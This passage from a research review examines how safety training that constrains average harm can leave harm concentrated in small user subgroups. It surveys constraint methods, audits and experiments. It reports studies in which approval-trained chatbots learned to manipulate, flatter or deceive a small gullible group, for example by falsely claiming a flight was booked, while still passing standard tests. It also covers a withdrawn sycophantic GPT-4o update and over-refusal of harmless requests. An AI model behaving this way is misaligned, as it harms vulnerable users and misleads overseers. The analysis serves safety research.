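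The average costs and the first set of safe shares come from a cost model that also guided the training. For the last column, GPT-4o scored replies to a different and mostly harder set of 518 prompts. RePO scored as safer than Safe RLHF on each starting model, under both the cost model and GPT-4o. The reward model also scored RePO's replies as more helpful. On Alpaca-7B, RePO raised the helpfulness score by 1.01 from its starting level, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71.

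Peng and colleagues reported these figures in the preprint, which they posted in October 2024 and last revised in February 2025. They make the same diagnosis in the abstract of the published version, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to ignoring costs below zero, but their comparison does not isolate that change. For Alpaca-7B, they used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both versions but used a learning rate two and a half times as high for RePO. A penalty that never falls may also push harder towards safety overall.

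The cost model's results fit that explanation. Across all eight models, the share of safe replies rises almost perfectly in step with falling average cost, whichever method produced them. RePO on Llama3.2-3B and Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B had nearly the same average cost (−12.43 and −12.50) and share of safe replies (91.46% and 90.58%). If RePO worked mainly by reducing cancellation, it should produce more safe replies at the same average cost. The two models did differ widely in GPT-4o's evaluation, 68.60% against 51.16%, but they had different starting models. Training the same starting model with each method to the same average cost would be a clearer test.

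Both Safe RLHF models ended training far below the limit of zero, so their results do not show how much harm would remain in a model right at the limit.

The experiment measures cancellation across prompts, not concentration in a subgroup. Safe RLHF left 9.42% of Alpaca-7B's replies unsafe. If these were spread evenly, every user would receive an unsafe reply about one time in eleven. If they all went to one group of users, that group could receive unsafe replies almost every time. The average cost and the share of safe replies would be the same in both cases, and Peng and colleagues collected no data on users that could distinguish them.

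The share of replies that GPT-4o judged safe varied by type of prompt. Safe RLHF raised Alpaca-7B's share from 15.5% to 66.3% on malicious instructions, but only from 16% to 22% on prompts about everyday physical dangers, such as one asking for a reason to hold soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque. RePO reached 84.7% on malicious instructions and 49% on physical dangers.

Protection is uneven here, but averaging may not be the main cause. The prompts about physical dangers came from outside the training data, and a small model may not detect that the advice is dangerous. These prompts were also RePO's weakest category, even though RePO does not count extra safety elsewhere.

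## Evidence of harm to small groups in trained language models

The Safe RLHF experiments measured how many replies were unsafe, but not which users received them. Research on training from user feedback does distinguish between users, and shows that a language model can learn to harm a small group while treating everyone else well. Tests of released models have found that safety training protects some groups much better than others. It is less clear whether a constraint on an average caused any of this.

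### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up. Companies have an interest in this kind of training because users give feedback for free and use a chatbot more when it pleases them. Language models played the users and rated the replies, since experimenting on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

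The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that had already been through safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations up or down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped improving.

In the first experiments, every simulated user could be pleased by harmful replies. For example, a user tempted by drugs approved of being encouraged to take them, and a user who wanted a flight was happier when the chatbot falsely claimed to have booked it. The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds.

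Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful replies, while the other 98% preferred sound advice. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, which implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. It still singled out the 2% when their descriptions did not mention gullibility, so other cues were enough.

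This training maximised the average rating and had no disparity constraint. Each user's rating adds to the average separately, so the chatbot could raise its average by harming the 2% without changing how it treated anyone else. Nobody else had to be treated better to offset the harm, so cancellation played no part. The experiment does support the premises about recognition and capacity, because a model with 8 billion parameters could identify a 2% subgroup from a few words and give it different replies.

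Standard tests did not detect the change. When such users made up 2% of the users in training, the chatbot's scores for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) matched the original model's. The test prompts lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Even a test with the same mix of users would show little, because harming every member of a 2% group raises the overall rate of harm by only two percentage points.

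Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It improved scores on standard tests, however, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

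The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. A description that hints at gullibility is a clearer signal than most real conversations give, and simulated ratings may not match real people's. The models were also small. The 2% result comes from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, although Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

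### Users the model cannot tell apart

A close follow-up also used small models, but it directly tested what happens when a model cannot recognise the users who reward bad replies. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to improve the emotional state of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied only the share of such users, from 0 to 50%.

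They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model *endorsed* 34% of the at-fault posters, meaning it told them they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

When users' wishes were hidden during training, the model became more lenient with everyone. Its endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of users who wanted validation, and did not rise when training included no such users. Endorsement rose almost as much for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points).

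When the model could see what each user wanted, it endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed other at-fault posters 5 to 33 points less often than the original model had, depending on the training run and the grader. Whether the model could recognize the users who wanted validation therefore largely determined whether the harm was concentrated or spread out. In the hidden version, guesses about what a user wanted based on their opening message were right only 63% of the time after adjusting for group size, compared with 50% by chance.

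The second result also shows that disparities of opposite signs can arise without a constraint. Suppose the original model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters in both groups. About a quarter of users in these training runs wanted validation, so with the same mix of posters, the average change in endorsement would be between a fall of about 10 points and a rise of about 12. It could easily be zero, although nothing in the training required that.

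Standard sycophancy tests failed to detect most of the problem here too. On one set of tests, the Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original model, while their endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

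OpenAI's aggregate tests had looked good before the release. The model generally did well on standard sets of test prompts. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly" off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

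The case shows that a widely used product can behave harmfully even when its average approval rating is high. It is weaker evidence of harm to a small group, because OpenAI did not publish results for different kinds of user. The company described the model as noticeably more sycophantic overall, which resembles the general leniency in the Zhang experiment more than the targeting in the Williams experiment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI observed that a single default cannot suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

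OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gives an idea of how small the most vulnerable groups are:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers only users who explicitly indicated planning or intent. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to detect and that its estimates may change. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

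OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. An updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the version released that August. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. Even if a 65-point improvement applied to every message with signs of psychosis or mania, the rate across all messages would rise by less than a hundredth of a point, which is too little to detect in an overall average.

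### Approval in real conversations

The simulated experiments assume that some people reward replies that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They used automated classifiers to find signs that Claude might give users false beliefs, or make value judgements and personal decisions for them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

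In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. The exception was conversations in which users appeared to have acted against their own values, which had lower ratings and in which users often expressed regret.

Raw approval could therefore reward harm to a minority, but not every reward model necessarily does. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It picked the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite harmful influence. The replies it picked were problematic about as often as randomly selected ones, so it neither strongly encouraged harm nor discouraged it.

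Some developers train on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a method that combines a reward for predicted "love" reactions from users of Meta's chatbot with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The love reward sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users tend not to react warmly to them.

Chat logs from harmed users provide more detail, but without a comparison group they cannot show whether chatbots treated other users differently. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats submitted by people who reported psychological harm. In every participant's logs, the chatbot claimed romantic feelings or a strong friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities.

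### Protection by target group

A model can also be more likely to write hateful text about some groups than others. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested 14 language models on about 44,000 English and Portuguese prompts meant to elicit hateful text about one of 16 minority groups. They measured the *defence rate*, the share of prompts that did not elicit such text. Within a single model, this rate differed between groups by up to 42%. In English, it was 12 points above average for Black people and 8 points below average for disabled people.

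The groups here are the targets of the text. Anyone might have typed the prompts, so the results do not show how the models treat users who belong to these groups.

The gaps were often wider in larger models. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters had an overall defence rate of 2%, with a standard deviation between groups of 0.4 points. With 32 billion parameters, the overall rate was 16% and the standard deviation was 6.2 points. The larger model's defence rate was 31% for Black people, 7% for people with mental disabilities and 8% for people with physical disabilities.

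Some of this widening is arithmetic, because a model that fails almost every time has little room for differences between groups. But the standard deviation also grew relative to the average, from about a fifth of it to two-fifths. The least protected groups gained much less than others, but they did not become worse off, since 7% is well above the smaller model's 2%.

Larger models were not always safer or more consistent across groups. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, had a defence rate of 36% and a standard deviation of 5.9 points. It was safer than Qwen3-32B, and its defence rate varied less across groups relative to its average.

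Differences between the prompts may explain part of the gaps. Brito and colleagues based the prompts on a separate sample of about 2,000 hateful texts for each group in each language. If the texts about one group were more blatant, models would recognise them more easily.

### Usefulness by language

Safety training can also make a model less helpful with harmless requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They took four models with 27 to 72 billion parameters and made a second version of each by disabling the internal signal that leads it to refuse. Both versions answered harmless requests that sounded risky, and another model judged which reply was more helpful. The *safety cost* is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the reply from the version with the refusal signal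 disabled.

Safeguards reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English, most clearly in Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B. In many of these languages, they also added less protection against harmful requests. Refusals explained only part of the lost helpfulness, because even when both versions answered, the one with safeguards tended to give less detail and less practical help.

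In Qwen3-32B, by contrast, safeguards reduced usefulness most in English because they were less likely to activate in other languages. Speakers of those languages kept more of the model's usefulness but had weaker protection.

Disabling a safeguard might damage a model in other ways, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B from the same base model. Both learned from 60,000 multilingual examples. One also learned from 20,000 English safety examples, and the other from 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. The judge preferred the version without safety data in 57.9% of English comparisons, but in an average of only 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. English speakers lost the most here, as they did with the released Qwen3. Which language group loses therefore depends on how developers train the model.

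### Rival explanations

Several causes could produce gaps like these, and each predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | The gap exists without a constraint and shrinks when training covers the group better |
| English-centred training | Safety training has its strongest effects in the languages and cultures that its data cover |
| Biased grader in the test | The gap shrinks when fair human raters grade the same replies |
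| Biased grader in training | The gap remains under human grading but changes with a new reward model |
| Users who reward harm | Harm follows users' approval, with or without a constraint |
| Constraint on an average | The gap appears with the constraint, and other people receive better-than-required treatment |

Scarce data is a plausible cause of the differences between target groups, but a group may not need many examples of its own. Brito and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B extra safety training that left out every prompt about Native Americans, and its defence rate on those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%. The model applied what it had learned from prompts about other groups. The researchers did not check whether it also began refusing harmless requests.

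Results can also differ between groups that have equal amounts of training data. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained seven small models to predict how demographic groups in Singapore answer survey questions, using the same number of examples for each group. On new combinations of traits, such as age and ethnicity, average accuracy rose by 17 points and the accuracy gap between groups narrowed, but the relative gap in error size widened.

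The gap between groups widened only as a fraction of the worst group's error, and errors shrank for every group. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, Malays aged 55 to 64 had the largest average error both before and after training, and it fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the answer scale. The smallest average error was 0.232 before training, for Chinese people aged 16 to 24, and 0.145 afterwards, for Chinese people aged 25 to 34. The absolute gap between the largest and smallest errors therefore narrowed slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070. The training involved no constraint.

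English-centred training is the explanation with the most direct support. The two matched Qwen3-8B models differed only in their safety data, and only the version with English safety data showed the larger loss in English. Brito and colleagues similarly attribute their results to safety data that reflect American public debate. The gaps they measured were smaller in Portuguese, at 5 points above average for Black people and 4 below for disabled people. This is consistent with their explanation, but they did not vary the safety data to test it.

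Bias in the test graders seems unlikely to explain the language results. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese each regraded about 100 comparisons, and agreed with the automated judge about equally well in all three languages. For the target groups, the automated graders matched human raters on about 90% of replies overall, but errors could be more common for particular groups. The choice of grader can also affect the size of a result without changing its direction. In the Zhang experiment, endorsement of posters who asked for honesty rose 3 to 4 points per 10-point step according to two graders, and 1 point according to a third.

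Human judgement is an imperfect standard for the rarest cases. When OpenAI's clinicians rated replies to people in distress, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A biased grader in training can also keep a model from meeting a constraint. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text, to give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. The automated scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the multiplier on refusals kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests. This made the harm limit harder to meet, and the rate of harmful replies fell only from 13.1% to 11.9%. With corrected scores, it fell to 6.1%.

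### Detecting the effect of a constraint

A constraint effect should appear when an experimenter switches the constraint on and grow as the limit tightens. What grows needs a precise definition. The earlier language-model example had a small group of high-gain prompts, which made up 2% of the total and earned the most reward for unsafe replies. Tighter limits in that example give the following results:

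| Limit on average cost | Unsafe replies, ordinary prompts | Unsafe replies, high-gain prompts | High-gain share of all unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 98% | 3% |
| 0 | 49% | 95% | 4% |
| −0.5 | 24% | 86% | 7% |
| −0.9 | 4% | 47% | 19% |

Harm to the small group falls at every step, but the group's share of the remaining harm keeps rising. The gap between the two groups' harm rates widens at first and then narrows. An experimenter who looked only at the gap, or only at the small group's rate, could miss that the remaining harm is increasingly concentrated in the small group. By contrast, an equality constraint like the one Nabi and colleagues studied can leave a small group worse off than it would be without any constraint.

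Few of the experiments vary a constraint at all:

| Study | Constraint switched on and off | Several limits compared | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | No | No | By type of user |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | By type of user |
| Brito and colleagues | No | No | By target of the text |
| Yoon and colleagues | No, but safety data on and off | No | By language |
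| Han | Yes | Yes | By type of prompt |

The Han experiment comes closest to testing for harm to small groups. In one comparison, models trained with limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave harmful replies to 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% of new harmful requests, respectively. The results by prompt type give no sign that difficult cases failed to improve under the limit. Compared with ordinary training, the largest improvement was on requests with the harmful intent hidden in an image, where harmful replies fell from 10.1% to 5.1%. However, that comparison also changed how training scaled the rewards, so the improvement can't be attributed to the limit alone, and results by prompt type don't show how the limit affected different groups of users.

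Pandit and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with their fixed-penalty variant, using the same cost model for both. Human raters judged 57.0% of replies safe under Safe RLHF and 67.5% under the fixed penalty. In a separate test of their full method, which also used a new cost model, failures on prompts about physical harm fell from 8 in 20 to 1 in 20, while failures on economic harm stayed at 2 in 20. Both methods limit only the average cost, so averaging cannot explain the difference between them. The experiments on "safety compensation" compared objectives with and without credit for extra safety, but included no data about users.

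A better test would combine the users from the Williams experiment with the limits from the Han experiment, and record harm separately for the 2% of users in the small group and the other 98%. Varying the size of the small group would then distinguish the effect of a constraint from that of a fixed penalty on harm, since only a constraint makes replies to everyone else safer as the group grows. Zhang and colleagues varied the size of a group of validation-seekers without using a constraint. When users' wishes were hidden, enlarging this group made the model's replies worse for everyone else.

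## Constraints and audits that protect small subgroups

Developers do not need to wait for that experiment, because several requirements limit the harm to a small subgroup, whatever its cause. In the table, d is the disparity, b is a limit the developer chooses, and the last column gives the highest average disparity that a subgroup with population share p can have.

| Requirement | Formula | Highest average disparity of the subgroup |
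|---|---|---|
| Positive-part budget | E[max(d, 0)] ≤ b | b/p |
| Separate limits | E[d] ≤ b within each named group | b, if the subgroup has its own limit |
| Worst-group objective | Minimise the largest group average | The lowest maximum that training can reach, if the subgroup is on the list |
| CVaR limit at share α | CVaR of d at α ≤ b | b, if p is at least α |
| Stochastic dominance | No quantile of d higher than in a reference model | The reference model's average over its worst-off share p |
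| Limit for every prompt | E[d] ≤ b for each prompt | b, for any group of prompts |

The order is roughly from weakest to strongest, and the stronger requirements tend to cost more in performance or computing.

### Removing the credit for better treatment

A positive-part penalty removes the credit that makes cancellation possible, so with b = 0 it protects everyone. Peng and colleagues prove that a limit on every reply, C(x, y) ≤ 0, is equivalent to maximising

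average reward − KL penalty − λE[max(C(x, y), 0)]

with λ free to grow without bound.

Training can only approximate this. The usual search for a multiplier, λ, relies on Slater's condition, which requires some solution to keep the constrained quantity strictly below its limit. Here the limit is zero, and an average of positive parts cannot fall below zero, so no solution meets the condition. Peng and colleagues therefore never lower λ, but they cap it to keep training manageable. At the cap, λ acts as a fixed penalty weight, and unsafe replies can still improve the training objective where they gain the most reward.

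With a budget above zero, one group can still use most of it, as in the three-group example. In the language-model example with 2% high-gain prompts, a budget of 0.05 leads to the same policy as a limit of −0.9 on average cost. That policy gives unsafe replies to 47% of high-gain prompts and 4% of the others. The results match because every reply in that example has a cost of either −1 or +1, so both rules limit the share of unsafe replies. Taking the positive part matters when some safe replies have much lower costs than others, as they do under the Safe RLHF cost model.

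### Separate limits for named groups

A developer can give each named group g its own limit and its own multiplier, which the usual loop updates:

λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + step size × (group's average disparity − b))

Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, apply this method to *pruning*, which removes most of a neural network's connections so that it can run on small devices. They measure disparity as a group's drop in accuracy minus the drop for the whole population. When they removed 90% of the connections from a network that predicts race from photographs of faces and retrained it in the ordinary way, the group labelled "Others" lost about 10 percentage points more accuracy than the whole population. Using a separate multiplier for each group reliably reduced such gaps on the training data, and the method handled hundreds of groups with little extra computing.

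The multipliers are noisy for small groups because a batch of training data may contain only a few members. Hashemizadeh and colleagues store recent measurements to smooth out the noise. They also limit only above-average losses, because limiting losses in both directions would make the range of acceptable models narrow compared with the noise. None of the methods they tested, including their own, reduced the disparities on new data.

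Harm can still be concentrated within a group that a constraint names. If the constraint allows women an average disparity of up to 0.1, a tenth of them can have a disparity of 1 while the rest have none.

The developer can also choose which part of a group's outcomes to equalise. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) note that making the whole distribution of predictions identical across groups can greatly reduce accuracy. They require the distributions to match only at selected points, such as the median or a lender's cut-off score, and use a multiplier for each group at each point. Their bound on the remaining violation shrinks with more calibration data but contains a constant that depends on the smallest group's share. Equalising approval rates at a cut-off also leaves the rest of the score distribution unconstrained.

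### Worst-group objectives

Instead of choosing limits, a developer can minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. *Group-Robust DPO*, as the survey *RLHF* (2025) describes it, applies this idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It minimises, over models, the maximum over weights of

Σ w_g × (average loss in group g)

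plus a KL penalty. The weights w_g are non-negative and sum to one, so the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, training raises that group's weight gradually. The survey reports that the method narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served demographic groups by 34% on a benchmark of opinions, with no change in the average win rate.

Noise is a serious problem here because the objective focuses on the groups with the most extreme results. Suppose there are 100 groups with 50 test cases each, and the true harm rate is 5% in all of them. The worst-looking group will most likely show a rate of 14%, and training will shift weight to it even though its true rate is no higher. A group with unavoidably high losses causes a different problem, as it can hold most of the weight without improving and leave little for the other groups.

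These methods need a list of groups. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) describes a method that works without one by minimising the worst average loss over all populations within a certain distance of the training population. If the distance is large enough to include a subgroup, this worst case is an upper bound on the subgroup's average loss, even if no one knows the subgroup exists.

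### Limits on the worst-off share

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes that idea concrete. At share α, it is the average disparity of the worst-off α of the population. A formula that is easier to optimise gives the same number:

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(d − η, 0)]/α

A limit on CVaR at share α bounds the average disparity of every subgroup G with share p ≥ α. The proof takes two lines:

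1. Each d is at most η + max(d − η, 0), so the average of d in G is at most η plus the average of max(d − η, 0) in G.
2. Since max(d − η, 0) is never negative, its average in G is at most E[max(d − η, 0)]/p, which is at most E[max(d − η, 0)]/α.

This holds for every η, including the one that gives the CVaR. The bound is exact because the worst-off share α is itself such a subgroup. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses this equivalence to test models without needing a list of groups.

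In the linear example with groups of 90%, 8% and 2%, a CVaR limit of 0.1 at α = 2% would have the same result as limiting each group to 0.1, but no one would have to name the groups. Unlike a limit on the standard deviation, a CVaR limit does not penalise unusually good treatment.

Protection weakens for subgroups whose share is smaller than α. If no disparity is negative, a subgroup with share p can have an average disparity of up to αb/p, so this limit would allow an average of 0.4 in a 0.5% subgroup. Lowering α protects smaller subgroups but leaves fewer cases for estimating the tail. Li and colleagues suggest setting α to 5% for a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, which is the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

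### What the tail is taken over

CVaR protects subgroups of people only if its tail is made up of people. Suppose each user sends one prompt, and an unsafe reply counts as a harm of 1 and a safe reply as 0. Model A always gives unsafe replies to the same 2% of users. Model B gives each user an unsafe reply with a probability of 2%. The table compares the two models' harm, with each CVaR at α = 2%.

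| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CVaR over users, using each user's average harm | 1 | 0.02 |
| CVaR over all replies together | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR over the replies to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.02 | 1 |

A tail computed over users shows that model A concentrates harm by failing the same users every time. A tail computed over all replies still gives a valid upper bound for subgroups, but it doesn't distinguish A from model B. Averaging the per-prompt tails makes A look fifty times better than B, even though A's harm falls on the same users.

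Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use this per-prompt form, with low reward in place of harm. They train a single model and let users adjust α without retraining. As intended, their objective discourages rare bad replies to a typical prompt, but a small group of prompts with consistently bad replies has little effect on the average.

Auditors see individual replies, not each user's average harm, so measuring harm among the worst-affected users takes an extra step. Li and colleagues train a separate model to predict the average loss from chosen features, such as age, race or a description of the prompt, and then average the highest predictions. The result covers only subgroups that those features can distinguish.

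They also propose reporting the smallest α for which the worst-off share α of users has an acceptable average loss. If an average harm of at most 0.1 is acceptable, the smallest α for model A is 20%, because the worst-off 20% of its users includes all of the 2% and averages exactly 0.1. Model B meets this threshold at any α.

A quantile limit is weaker than a CVaR limit. It might require that no more than 1% of prompts exceed some harm score, but those prompts could exceed it by any amount and could all come from one group. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method designed to control such quantiles and reports them up to the 99th percentile on 700 harmful test prompts, only seven of which lie above that percentile.

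### Stochastic dominance

One model's harms *stochastically dominate* another's if they are at least as high at every quantile. A developer can require the starting model's harms to dominate the trained model's, so that training does not raise harm at any quantile. The average harm to any subgroup that makes up a share p of the population is then no higher than the average for the worst-off share p under the starting model. A particular subgroup can still end up worse off. If the starting model fails one 2% group and the trained model instead fails a different 2% group equally badly, the distribution of harm is unchanged, so the requirement is still met.

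Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, build a training method, RAD, on this idea. Its constraint is

∫ w(q) × max(Q_start(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, w(q) is a weight and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, and CVaR weights count only the highest costs.

The constraint adds up improvements and leaves out quantiles that get worse. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model would pass if its costs were 11 lower at 98% of quantiles and 100 higher at the top 2%. Chittepu and colleagues therefore guarantee a lower CVaR only if no quantile in the tail gets worse. They report that such worsening typically approaches zero by the end of training.

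The experiments compared RAD with Safe RLHF by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. A cost model measured the share of safe replies. GPT-4o-mini then compared replies to HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training.

| Training | Safe replies | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
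| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, single-quantile weight | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties. Emphasising the tail seems to help, since the version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF. But the results come from three training runs, and the CVaR version's 4-point lead on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between runs. That version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, even though its tail cost was lower. RAD takes its tail over prompts and replies together, so these results cannot show whether the remaining harm fell on particular users.

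### One constraint for every query

A search engine can treat two kinds of document equally on average while favouring one kind on some queries and the other kind on different queries. A separate limit on the disparity for each query would prevent this, and would protect any group of queries. But new queries keep arriving, so if each had its own multiplier, training would update most multipliers only once.

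Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*, train a second network to set the multipliers. The network takes a description of the query as input, so similar queries get similar multipliers. If it is too simple, it cannot enforce every constraint. If it gives all queries the same multiplier, the method enforces the constraints only on average across queries.

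They tested it on Microsoft search data, dividing documents into two groups by a quality score. For each query, they measured how often a relevant document from one group ranked below a less relevant one from the other. The constraint allowed the two groups' error rates to differ by at most 0.25.

| Constraint | Ranking error on new queries | Excess over the limit, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
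| None | 39.4% | 0.28 |
| On the average over queries | 40.0% | 0.25 |
| On each query | 41.2% | 0.20 |

The per-query method reduced the largest violations, but in a tenth of new queries the gap still exceeded the limit by about 0.2 or more.

Narasimhan and colleagues also applied the method to 535 overlapping groups in the data on crime in US communities, leaving out groups with less than 1% of the data. The constraints required each group's error rate to be no more than one percentage point above the overall rate. On new data, the 95th-percentile violation fell from 9 points without constraints to 5 points with the largest multiplier network, while the overall error rate rose from 15% to 21%. A single shared multiplier reduced the violation on the training data, but the violation on new data was 11 points.

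The same technique can handle unreliable group labels. It imposes a constraint for every assignment of people to groups that is consistent with the known rate of labelling errors. On US census data, the classifier's error rate was 14.5% without constraints, 14.7% with constraints at the lowest level of label noise, and 18.9% with constraints at the highest.

### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues protect a very large collection of subgroups by treating training as a game between two algorithms. The *learner* wants an accurate classifier, and the *auditor* looks for unfairness. Each round has two steps:

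1. The auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation in the learner's classifiers so far and puts a penalty of size C on it.
2. The learner trains a new classifier to minimise its errors plus the penalties from earlier rounds.

The final system picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each decision. If both algorithms solve their steps perfectly, the system is almost as accurate as the best classifier that is fair to every subgroup in the collection. Each subgroup's share-weighted violation is at most γ + (1 + 2ν)/C, where γ is the chosen tolerance and ν is the error in solving the game.

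The extra term matters for small subgroups. With C = 100, it is about 0.01, which allows an additional gap of 50 percentage points for a 2% subgroup. Reducing that additional gap to half a percentage point would require C = 10,000. In the version with a proven running time, the number of rounds grows with the fourth power of C, so this hundredfold increase would require 100 million times as many rounds. Kearns and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiments, which runs faster but has no proven running time.

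The auditor's search is computationally hard, however large the sample. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants but 90% of those in a certain 10% subgroup. Someone who guessed "accepted" for members of the subgroup and "rejected" for everyone else would be right 58% of the time, versus 50% by chance. Finding an unfair subgroup is therefore equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance. Computer scientists call this problem *weak agnostic learning*. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always solve it in a reasonable time, even when the rules are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

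*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* proves that the search stays hard even when the attributes follow a bell curve and each subgroup consists of everyone above a threshold on some weighted sum of those attributes. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend this to subgroups that each contain exactly half the population. Both proofs assume that *learning with errors*, a problem used in cryptography, is hard to solve. Since these half-population subgroups are all large, the difficulty comes from the number of possible weighted sums, not from small subgroup size.

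These results concern the worst case. Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary learning methods often succeed on problems that are hard in theory, and their own auditor used linear regression. Anyone can check on new data whether a subgroup flagged by such an auditor is treated unfairly, but an unfair subgroup may still exist even if the auditor finds none.

### How much data an audit needs

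Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 5% of prompts from a 1% subgroup and to 1% of all other prompts. An audit of 10,000 random prompts would include about 100 from the subgroup. The standard error of the subgroup's harm rate would be

√(0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. Five harmful replies in 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The same audit would measure the overall rate to within about 0.1 points. For a 0.1% subgroup with the same 5% rate, it would include about ten prompts and have a 60% chance of finding no harm at all.

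Sampling the subgroup deliberately helps a great deal:

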